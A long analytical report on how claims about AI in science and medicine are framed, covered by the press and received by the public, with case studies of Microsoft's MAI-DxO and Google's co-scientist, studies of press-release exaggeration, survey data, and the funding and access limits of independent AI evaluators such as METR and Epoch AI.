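In medicine, the choice of human baseline can matter even more. On 30 June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to imitate a panel of doctors. In a simulated case, it asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. On case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right up to 85% of the time, more than four times as often as a group of experienced physicians. Mikhail (2025), in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, put the "four times" comparison in the headline.

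Microsoft's test used 304 cases and a panel of 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The doctors scored only 20%, according to OR Manager's *Microsoft AI outperforms doctors in diagnostic accuracy, cost efficiency* (2025). The cases were among the hardest in medicine, and the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. Microsoft disclosed that restriction and defended it as a fair comparison with unaided human performance, but doctors facing a baffling case normally look things up and ask a specialist. The Stack's subheading, "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?", raised another objection, that a system good at rare diseases may not be good at common ones.

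The size of such a ratio depends heavily on the doctors' score. Because the doctors scored 20%, MAI-DxO's 85% made it about 4.3 times as accurate. If doctors who could consult textbooks and colleagues had scored 40% on the same cases (an invented figure), the same 85% would have made it about 2.1 times as accurate, and even a perfect system would have been only 2.5 times as accurate. The "four times" headline was possible only on a test where doctors scored 25% or less.

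Counting mistakes can make the ratio look large again. In the same invented example, the doctors would be wrong 60% of the time and MAI-DxO 15%, so the doctors would make four times as many errors. The percentages are more informative than either ratio. None of these figures can show whether patients do better, because this test used only simulated cases. Finding out would take a trial with real patients.

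### What outsiders had checked

Two outside laboratories had measured almost all of the designs before Anthropic announced the binders. Zhang had reviewed the report on the enzyme system before Anthropic announced it, but all six of the report's authors worked for Anthropic, and it had not been peer reviewed. Microsoft ran its own test in 2025 and published the result before peer review.

The doubtful parts of these three results are the comparisons with people: whether biologists already knew about the repeats, whether experts would have designed better binders, and how well doctors do with their usual sources of help. The disputes are not mainly about the basic observations, and Mestre, who complained about Anthropic's claim, says his team saw the same repeats. Anthropic could test the binder comparison directly by giving expert designers the same targets, tools and budget, and mixing their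 designs into the same shuffled batch as Claude's.

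## How news organisations report the claims

Most people hear about a result like Anthropic's protein binders or Microsoft's diagnostic system from a news story, and many read only the headline. In February 2025, several outlets reported that an AI system from Google had taken two days to solve a "superbug" problem that took scientists ten years. Readers can use public documents to trace where most of that claim came from.

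### The superbug story

José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA get from one species of bacteria to another. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Because a tail usually fits only one species, most phages infect only one. Bacteria also carry stretches of DNA called phage satellites, which exploit phages to spread. One family of satellites, the cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), makes its own heads but no tails. The team had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in very different bacteria, including one that was present in seven species.

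*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heads leave the cell without tails and pick up spare ones from phages that infect other species. The tail then determines which bacteria receive the DNA. To test this, the team mixed heads made in *Klebsiella* with tails made by phages of *E. coli* and checked whether the DNA reached other species.

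Before publishing, the Imperial scientists gave the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a set of cooperating agents built on the company's Gemini 2.0 model. The agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them through simulated debates. The system did no laboratory work. It returned five hypotheses, and the top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs spread by combining with the tails of many different phages.

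On 19 February, Google's announcement, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025), presented the system as a way to speed up scientific and biomedical discovery. Imperial's press release, Levey's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, was fairly careful. It said that the scientists already knew the answer to their question and that the findings had not yet been peer reviewed. It also said that the system had drawn on research papers and "private documents submitted manually", but not which ones. The most enthusiastic line came from Penadés, who said the system had proposed the team's own hypothesis "in a fraction of the time". The release does not use the words "superbug", "solved" or "two days".

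The news coverage included all three ideas. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* took its quotations from the release, but its headline claimed much more than the release did. Much of the article's text is accurate. The system did take two days, and one of its suggestions was the answer the scientists already had. The article also notes that the results were not yet peer reviewed and that the team would still have needed to do the experiments.

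The word "superbug" was wrong, though. A superbug is a bacterium that resists antibiotics, while cf-PICIs are pieces of DNA that can carry resistance genes between bacteria. The question was also how cf-PICIs spread, not how to stop them. Someone who saw only the headline might well have thought that AI had found a way to treat a drug-resistant infection.

Other outlets worded the story differently. Within a week, BGR's *Google’s new AI solves superbug problems in two days* (2025) had described one problem as several. It also called the system "newly released", although Google didn't announce that it would open the system to individual researchers until May 2026, in Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). The Independent wrote that Imperial's researchers had managed to "recreate their own work much more quickly", which is less exciting but much more accurate. Horizons' *A new AI can generate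 correct hypotheses* (2025) had an accurate headline and quoted what Costa had told the BBC about the team's surprise. But it said that the viruses inject their DNA without a tail, when the discovery was that cf-PICIs steal one.

### The missing 2023 paper

Live Science also reported that an astonished Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and that Google said it didn't. There is no reason to doubt Google's reply, but it was about the unpublished results. Readers could easily have concluded that the system had seen none of the team's work on the subject.

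In March 2025, New Scientist reported that the system's input had included a 2023 paper by the same team. That paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, had already established that cf-PICIs make their own heads and need only phage tails to form complete particles. According to New Scientist, the team had assumed at the time that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages in the same cell. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from elsewhere, including from phages of other species. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together.

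This makes the result less impressive, but not worthless. Combining published findings into a hypothesis that turns out to be right is a large part of what scientists do, and the Imperial team had been slow to do it here. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) compared the co-scientist with other language models, and *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) reports that none of the others produced the correct hypothesis. This is evidence that the answer wasn't obvious from the literature, though it comes from one question, chosen by people who already knew the answer, and from models that are now long out of date.

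The comparison between two days and ten years is weaker. Levey wrote that the team had been thinking about the topic for over ten years, but a later Imperial release, O'Hare's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, dates the discovery of cf-PICIs to 2023. Unless the team knew about cf-PICIs long before publishing, it can't have spent ten years on the question it gave to the AI, only on the wider subject.

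Much of the team's time also went into experiments, which the AI did not do. He and colleagues write in their introduction that they first hypothesised that the heads could join the tails of other phages, and that this led them to investigate. Scientists often tidy the order of events in their introductions, but if this account is accurate, the AI's two days should be compared with the time the scientists took to think of the hypothesis, which none of the coverage reported. The Imperial scientists argued that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved them years, which is plausible but impossible to check.

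### What later papers added

The journal *Cell* published the laboratory work and the account of the AI test in 2025, so the biology has now passed peer review. A paper on the whole system followed in *Nature* in 2026. Peer review did not make the description of the inputs clearer. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write that the system reached the hypothesis "independently" and "with only minimal background information". O'Hare lists web searches, research papers and databases but leaves out the private documents that the first release mentioned. Dolan reports that the scientists provided only information that was public before their discovery. That may be accurate, but readers would not learn from it that the public information included the team's own paper about stealing tails.

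Dolan's story appeared in November 2025, about eight months after New Scientist's, and still had a headline in which the AI "just solved" a mystery that took humans a decade. The text is much better than the headline and includes a section on limitations. Live Science's article doesn't mention the 2023 paper. Anyone who looked for the missing context could find it, but not everyone who had read the original claim saw it.

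The *Nature* paper contains a better kind of test, in which nobody knew the answer beforehand, though its mixed result would have made a less exciting headline. The researchers asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia but that nobody had tested for it. Experts picked three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect on leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In the most sensitive of the four leukaemia cell lines, the dose that produced half the maximum effect was 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 in a line of cells without leukaemia. In two of the other leukaemia lines it was 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so it took more of the drug to harm those cells than the cells without leukaemia.

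The same paper reports that experts preferred the co-scientist's output to that of three other models on 11 research questions. They ranked the four outputs from 1 (best) to 4, and the co-scientist's average rank was 2.36. Random ranking would give each model an average of 2.5, and with only 11 questions, chance could easily move that average by 0.3. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions. A journalist who repeated "most preferred by experts" would quote the paper accurately but give readers a misleading impression.

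### Exaggeration in press releases

In the superbug story, the strongest wording was not in Imperial's release. Research on health news suggests that this is not the usual pattern. In 2014, Petroc Sumner of Cardiff University and colleagues published a study in the *BMJ* that compared 462 press releases about health research with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. Twenty leading British universities had issued the releases in 2011. The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

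| Exaggeration, compared with the journal article | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim that one thing causes another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

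These figures allow a rough estimate of how much exaggeration starts in the release. If every release leads to the same number of stories, then for conclusions about people, exaggerated stories that followed an exaggerated release make up 0.36 × 0.86, or 31%, of all stories. Exaggerated stories that followed other releases make up 0.64 × 0.10, or about 6%. So about five in six exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. For advice and for causal claims, the share is about 70%. Journalists add some exaggeration of their own, but on these figures most of it was already in the university's release.

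The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some findings may lead press officers and journalists to make the same mistake independently. A later study by some of the same researchers, using releases from 2014 and 2015, found the association again for causal claims and conclusions about people, but not for advice.

An experiment can separate the two explanations. In 2019, Rachel Adams and colleagues published a trial in *BMC Medicine* in which nine press offices let the team suggest changes to 312 press releases before issuing them. The team randomly assigned each release to get a headline and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could establish a cause, both, or neither. They then collected 2,257 news items about the releases.

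News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had assigned the press release to be revised to match it, and 52% of the time otherwise. The difference is small partly because press offices did not always accept the changes and many of the unchanged releases were already careful. When the researchers grouped releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time for releases that did so themselves and 32% for those that did not. This second comparison is not randomised, and press offices that accept careful wording may differ in other ways, so the effect of a careful release is hard to estimate.

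In the trial, releases with careful headlines and claims were also as likely to get news coverage as the other releases, at 55% in both groups. Sumner's team had also found little sign that exaggeration attracted more coverage. If the same is true for AI, a company or university would lose little publicity by toning down its announcements. But AI news may be different, because health releases compete with many similar ones, while a claim that AI has beaten scientists is unusual enough for its wording to attract coverage.

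### When the source is the company

Sumner's method requires a journal article to compare with the press release. A company's blog post often has no such article behind it, or only a technical report by its own staff. Reporters who want to check the post then have to find experts who can assess the work from scratch, often within hours. When there is a report, reporters can at least compare the post with it. Anthropic's post on protein binders, for example, makes bolder comparisons than its report.

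University press officers normally show a draft to the scientists before sending it out, but an employee can post a claim to thousands of followers without anyone else reading it first, as happened with the Erdős problems. If a journalist embeds the post in a story, the employee may later delete it while the headline based on it stays online.

In the superbug case, university scientists had chosen the question and the documents, so New Scientist could ask them what the system had received. When a company tests its own model in its own laboratory, reporters have no outside scientists to ask.

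Universities have interests too. Levey's release quotes Imperial's vice-provost on the university's new base in San Francisco and its record of partnerships with industry. Much of the coverage relied on the enthusiasm of Penadés and Costa, who were already working with Google and co-wrote the 2026 *Nature* paper. Their involvement doesn't make their account unreliable, and Penadés was open with New Scientist about the earlier work. But they were not outside experts, and Live Science quoted nobody else. A phage researcher outside the project might well have pointed out the 2023 paper on the first day.

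### Studies of AI news

In a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles about AI that six British outlets published over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's product, initiative or announcement. Companies also supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. This is good evidence that industry largely decided which AI stories became news, but much weaker evidence of exaggeration, since a story about a product launch can be sceptical.

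In 2026, Vicsek and colleagues studied the tone of 208 American articles from 2021 and 2022. They found that the articles were generally cautious, except for those that quoted only developers. The lack of critics may explain the exception, in which case reporters could fix the problem by interviewing one. But stories that quote only developers are probably also more likely to be short launch reports, written in a hurry and with little room for doubts. A comparison of published articles can't separate these explanations.

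The British and American results are compatible, because one study mainly counted topics and sources and the other assessed tone. They also cover different periods. The British sample falls well before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the American one almost entirely before it. A study from Manchester and Groningen followed three newspapers from 2020 to 2023, which includes the first year that large numbers of readers could try a chatbot themselves. None of these samples includes coverage of the events of 2025 and 2026, when companies opened their own laboratories and AI systems began to prove famous conjectures, something reporters could only speculate about in 2021.

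Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. An alarming article about AI taking scientists' jobs may rest on the same inflated claim as an enthusiastic one, even though researchers would count the alarming article as critical. An excited report that OpenAI's model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture would have been correct. Coverage of studies in which AI fails can also be inaccurate, for example when a headline about "AI" describes a two-year-old model.

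Researchers can measure accuracy only by comparing each story with the evidence behind it, as Sumner's team did for health. No study on a similar scale appears to have done this for AI news. Checking a large sample is slow. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues studied 21,773 items about language models in health. If a specialist needed half an hour to check each item against its source, the full set would take about 10,900 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work. A smaller study could take a hundred company announcements and record how each claim changed from the technical report to the launch post, the first news story and later stories. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that AI news contains a good deal of exaggeration, but nobody can say how much, or whether there is more than in health news.

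### Advice for journalists

The best-known guidance comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton. In 2022 they examined more than 50 news articles about AI and listed 18 recurring pitfalls. Some involve comparisons with people, such as describing a program as though it had intentions. Others involve exaggerated or untestable claims about progress. A third group involves relying on interested parties, including reusing a company's publicity terms and failing to mention conflicts of interest. In the rest, articles leave out limitations, play them down or attribute them to "sceptics" as though they were a matter of opinion.

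Several of these apply to the superbug story. The headlines compared the AI's time with the scientists' without explaining that the two had done different work, and the coverage relied on people who were collaborating with Google. The list would have helped a reporter notice these problems, but it is less useful for judging how much to discount a claim once the context is known, which requires knowledge of the field. Its warnings are also mainly about overstatement, so someone who followed it mechanically in 2026 could have dismissed a correct report of a major proof because the announcement came from a company and sounded extravagant.

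Newsrooms can also test the systems themselves. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to four AI assistants. The journalists judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers, so they have an interest in the result, and the models have since changed. But the journalists knew the subject well and did not have to rely on the companies' figures. This approach suits questions that reporters can mark themselves, but works less well for a new enzyme or a proof in number theory, which a newsroom would have to pay specialists to assess.

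There is little evidence that any of this makes AI stories more accurate. No trial appears to have randomly given some journalists Kapoor and Narayanan's list and compared their articles with other journalists' articles. The closest evidence is the trial of health press releases, which changed the releases instead of trying to change how reporters work. Its 312 releases led to more than seven news items each on average, so correcting one release could affect stories in several newsrooms. An AI company could run the same kind of experiment on its own announcements, for instance by randomly choosing which launch posts state the number of attempts and the amount of human help in the first paragraph.

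## What the public comes to believe

Pollsters ask Americans whether they like AI far more often than what they think it can do. Someone may dislike AI because they expect it to outperform doctors, so whether people like AI doesn't show how capable they think it is. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, although the wording affected the results. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

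### How capable people think AI is

A few surveys do cover AI's ability. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American citizens to compare AI with humans on three kinds of question. In a separate survey that spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people how much they trusted AI to "provide accurate information". In October 2025, a University of Wisconsin team asked 2,519 adults whether generative AI systems "can distinguish what is true and false" (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

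| Ability | Survey | Favourable to AI | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need factual knowledge | YouGov, July 2026 | 44% better than humans | 18% worse |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | YouGov, July 2026 | 33% better | 28% worse |
| Questions that need creativity | YouGov, July 2026 | 25% better | 37% worse |
| Providing accurate information | YouGov, spring 2026 | 47% trust it a great deal or a fair amount | 45% not much or not at all |
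| Telling true from false | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 26% agree | 48% disagree |

These answers are compatible, since a system can produce many correct facts and still fail to detect when it has made one up. But the ratings also depend on whom AI is compared with, and Americans rated it a better thinker than the average person by 4 points and than the average toddler by 45. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still think AI does worse than people on every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including giving medical advice. The share who think so about medical advice has fallen by 5 points, mostly because more people now think AI does it about as well as people do.

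Expectations are much higher for medical research. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults what impact AI would have on "medical research and discoveries" over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. Of the 13 areas the center asked about across two survey waves, this was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists.

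People are less hopeful about their own care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 37% expected the use of AI for things like diagnosis and treatment to improve health outcomes, 36% expected it to worsen them, and 26% expected little difference. Both questions are about effects, so they measure ability only indirectly. A respondent might think AI can diagnose cancer very well and still expect hospitals to use it badly.

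### Errors in both directions

No large survey appears to have asked people how a current model would do on a particular science test and then compared their answers with its score. Researchers can still check some beliefs against other evidence.

The clearest overestimates are about reliability. In the Wisconsin survey, 18% agreed that "with a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth", and another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed. The statement is false, because even the best models get some easy questions wrong. But 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer.

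The public sometimes underestimates AI too. When YouGov found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI or humans are better at complex reasoning, an OpenAI model had already disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. But "complex reasoning" is vague, and someone who had watched a chatbot miscount objects in a picture could reasonably have chosen humans. Pollsters can also be out of date. On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked whether AI will be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. OpenAI had by then published hundreds of results on open problems, so YouGov was asking people to predict something that had already happened.

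A public belief about AI can also become true because the models improve, even if the public has learned nothing. In an undated American survey by Public First, people thought AI was best at maths and weakest at sounding sympathetic. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, from summer 2026, reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic three years earlier. Anyone who assumed in 2023 that AI must be good at maths because computers are good at sums was wrong, but the same belief would be correct now. Chatbots easily sound sympathetic, contrary to what the respondents thought.

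People also misjudge AI because the word covers very different systems. Imperial College London reports a study of 115,973 breast scans in which Google's AI, as the second reader, detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. That system was built to read scans, so its success is weak evidence of how good a chatbot's medical advice is. People who judge it by a chatbot's mistakes will probably underestimate it, and people who read about the scans may then trust a chatbot too much with a list of symptoms. YouGov's *Which do you think is more likely to be better at accurately* (2026), a question for the British public, avoids this problem by specifying "a specialist artificial intelligence program" and a single task, spotting early breast cancer.

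People may also be wrong about which country leads in AI. In June 2026, 36% of Americans told Pew Research Center that China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12% said the reverse, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. The strongest public models come from American companies, so the most common answer is wrong if people had models in mind, though some may have been thinking of robots or factories.

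### AI experts and mathematicians

AI experts expect much more from AI in medicine than the public does. In a comparison that Pew published in April 2025, 84% of AI experts and 44% of American adults expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years. Pew recruited its experts largely from authors and speakers at AI conferences. They know more about AI systems than most people, but their careers depend on those systems, and few of them treat patients.

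There is less evidence about what working scientists believe. Live Science asked some of the world's leading mathematicians how close AI was to replacing them. Some doubted its problem-solving abilities in the short term, but most said it was developing frighteningly fast. Live Science interviewed only a few famous people, and mathematicians have seen more dramatic results from AI than most scientists have. Nobody seems to have asked the public and a representative sample of scientists the same questions about AI's abilities, though such a survey would be cheap.

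### From news to belief

Researchers have proposed several ways news could shape these beliefs. In agenda-setting, coverage influences which subjects people think about. Frequent stories about AI in medicine, for example, make the subject seem important, whatever their conclusions. In framing, coverage influences how people think about a subject. A story about a race between AI and scientists, for example, encourages readers to ask who won. Trust in the source also matters, because people are more likely to accept a claim from someone they consider honest and competent.

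*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which public attitudes to new technologies mirrored the stance of the news media. This is weak evidence that the media influence attitudes, since editors also choose stories to suit their readers. The trend in health also doesn't fit the simple idea that attitudes follow the media. Zhou and colleagues found that discussion of language models in health was positive and became more so between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Yet Pew found that Americans' expectations for patients' health were largely unchanged between 2022 and 2026, and that adults under 30 had become more pessimistic.

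Low trust in AI companies may help explain why. In a May 2026 CBS News poll (2026), 71% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, but 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power. A scientist's endorsement may make a company's claim more credible, though less than it once did. According to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 49% of adults were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it, down from 63% in 2020.

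### Experiments that changed the description

Experiments can show whether a description of AI causes a belief, which surveys can't. The most relevant experiment is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 American online workers each used one of six language models. Each person first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they were about to use, a third about a better one, and the rest about a worse one.

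Before anyone had used a model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average and the undersold group at 4.79. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the oversold group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the undersold group about 68% of the time. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease of use.

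Reading a page about a top model instead of a bottom one probably had a larger effect than the 0.67-point difference between the groups. Two-thirds of the oversold group read about a top model and two-thirds of the undersold group read about a bottom one, while the rest of both groups read about a middle one. The 0.67 points are therefore about two-thirds of the full difference between the top and bottom pages, which would be about 1 point on the seven-point scale.

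Participants then used the model to generate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The gap narrowed but did not close. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but how well they did on the tasks did not. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, not on how it had been described. The oversold group's acronyms were about twice as close to the model's own wording, which is some sign of greater reliance. Each task could take as little as five minutes, so weeks of use might close the gap.

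The effects were smaller when the cues were weaker. Mao, Shi and Jia (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more kinds of things, but the display had no reliable effect on the other five outcomes. This suggests that people don't automatically infer general ability from a list of features. The pages in the other experiment contained explicit scores and a comparison with other models, as company launch posts often do.

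Changing a belief may not change behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Labels that disclosed the flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's performance, by 0.11 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes closer to media coverage, because it used videos that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. But it mainly studies what kind of mind people think a model has.

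None of these experiments used a news story or tested a claim about AI in science. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could show some people the headline that Google's AI had cracked a ten-year superbug problem, show others The Independent's more careful wording, and ask both groups what they thought the AI had done and whether they would trust it with a new problem.

### Learning from using chatbots

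The main rival explanation is that people base their beliefs on their own experience with chatbots, which more than a billion people now use. In a survey of 5,154 American adults, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool by summer 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. Some evidence favours this explanation. In the Wisconsin survey, 53% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, while 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that perceived expertise predicted trust in ChatGPT but reputation did not.

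Heavy users also think more highly of AI. In the Annenberg survey, 72% of them expected it to benefit medical research, compared with 31% of people who had not used AI in the past month. But 95% of the heavy users had also heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 46% of the non-users, so the gap could come from using AI or from hearing about it. It could also arise because people who already thought well of AI use it more. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned.

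Age complicates both explanations. In the Annenberg survey, adults under 30 used AI more than those over 65 and had heard more about it. Yet only 43% of the younger group expected it to benefit medical research, compared with 63% of the older group. Something else, perhaps worry about jobs, must be lowering young people's expectations.

People also seem to learn little about AI from using it. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for everyone, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks and underestimate how often they use it. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task.

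Everyday use is least informative about advanced science. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot can learn whether it writes well, but not whether it can prove a new theorem or design a protein. To judge those abilities, people have to rely on the news, rely on other people, or guess from what they have seen. Direct use therefore explains people's beliefs about how well chatbots write or handle simple facts better than it explains their beliefs about whether chatbots can make discoveries.

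An experiment could separate the influence of using AI from the influence of reading news about it. Researchers would recruit people who rarely use AI and offer a random half of them a free three-month subscription to a leading model. They would also send a random half of each group a weekly selection of real news stories about AI in science. Everyone would answer the same questions before and after, some about tasks they could try themselves and others about tasks they couldn't.

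A study would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in a belief that about half of people hold. If only half of those offered the subscription used it, the average effect would halve and the study would need about four times as many participants. Repeating questions in an existing panel would be cheaper. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves, but it asked about medical research only in the first, so nobody can tell whether those who started using AI between the waves changed their minds about it.

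## Who the independent evaluators are and what limits their independence

Most reporters, and readers who can't judge an AI's mathematics or biology themselves, need someone else to check it. Only a few organisations do this regularly, and nearly all of them depend on the developers for something, such as money, free computing or access to the model.

### Who does the checking

Three non-profits often appear in news about new models. Epoch AI runs science and mathematics benchmarks and publishes the scores with error bars, as it did when it compared its GPQA Diamond results with eight published scores. ARC Prize mostly tests models on its own puzzle games rather than on science. METR studies whether companies are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents. It began by measuring what agents can do on a computer, and it now also investigates incidents and assesses companies' arguments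 about risk.

METR's most relevant recent result comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

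Artificial Analysis, a commercial firm, tests many companies' models and publishes rankings. In one of its recent science results, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond. First Proof, by a group of university mathematicians, has one of the most informative academic results. Four AI systems together solved seven of its ten new problems. Academic groups usually explain their methods in more detail than companies do, but many test only a few systems and don't repeat the tests for each new model.

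The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. They focus on security and dangerous abilities, so their work is of limited help in judging whether a model can make a discovery. They also need the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary.

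### Money, access and the right to publish

It is more useful to ask who controls each part of an evaluator's work than whether the evaluator is independent. An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still need its permission to see a model, or take the money and still publish whatever it finds. The table shows who controls each part for METR, for Epoch AI's first version of FrontierMath, and for Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

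| | METR | Transluce, at OpenAI | Epoch AI, on FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly donors; AI companies give free model use but no money | Not OpenAI, although it covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI paid for 300 problems |
| Who grants access? | The company under assessment | OpenAI, which must also approve the staff | Epoch may test any model it can get access to |
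| Who sees the test material? | The company, when METR reviews its records | OpenAI, because Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI sees the problems and most of the solutions |
| Who can edit or delay publication? | Anthropic could redact non-public information | OpenAI reads the report first and can request redactions | Epoch publishes scores freely, but needed permission to name OpenAI as a funder |
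| Who picks the topic? | At OpenAI, METR will set priorities within an agreed scope | The two agreed on OpenAI's alignment tests | Epoch conceived the benchmark and then looked for a funder |

Of the three evaluators, METR has the most independent funding. It doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But the companies let it use their models for free, which it describes as "significant free tokens". Without this, it would have to pay for its tests or run fewer of them. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors, so the non-profit and government evaluators aren't entirely separate.

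METR's donors are also presumably more worried than average about losing control of AI, and alarming findings attract more attention than reassuring ones. There is no sign that this has distorted METR's results, and the wide range around its Anthropic estimate suggests some care. Still, readers who discount a company's figures because of its incentives have reason to consider evaluators' incentives too.

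Redaction is a bigger problem for readers. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The reason is plausible, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

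### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, according to The Decoder. The following month, OpenAI used the benchmark to advertise o3. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support at about the same time but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

A contractor objected in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email about the problems or write them in online editors, in case they leaked. According to the post, most of them seemed to believe that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, had apologised and said that the contract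 with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure.

Epoch AI's fuller explanation, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, shows that the contract only partly explains why Epoch didn't disclose OpenAI's funding sooner. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never prevented Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and Epoch accepted that it should have told them more.

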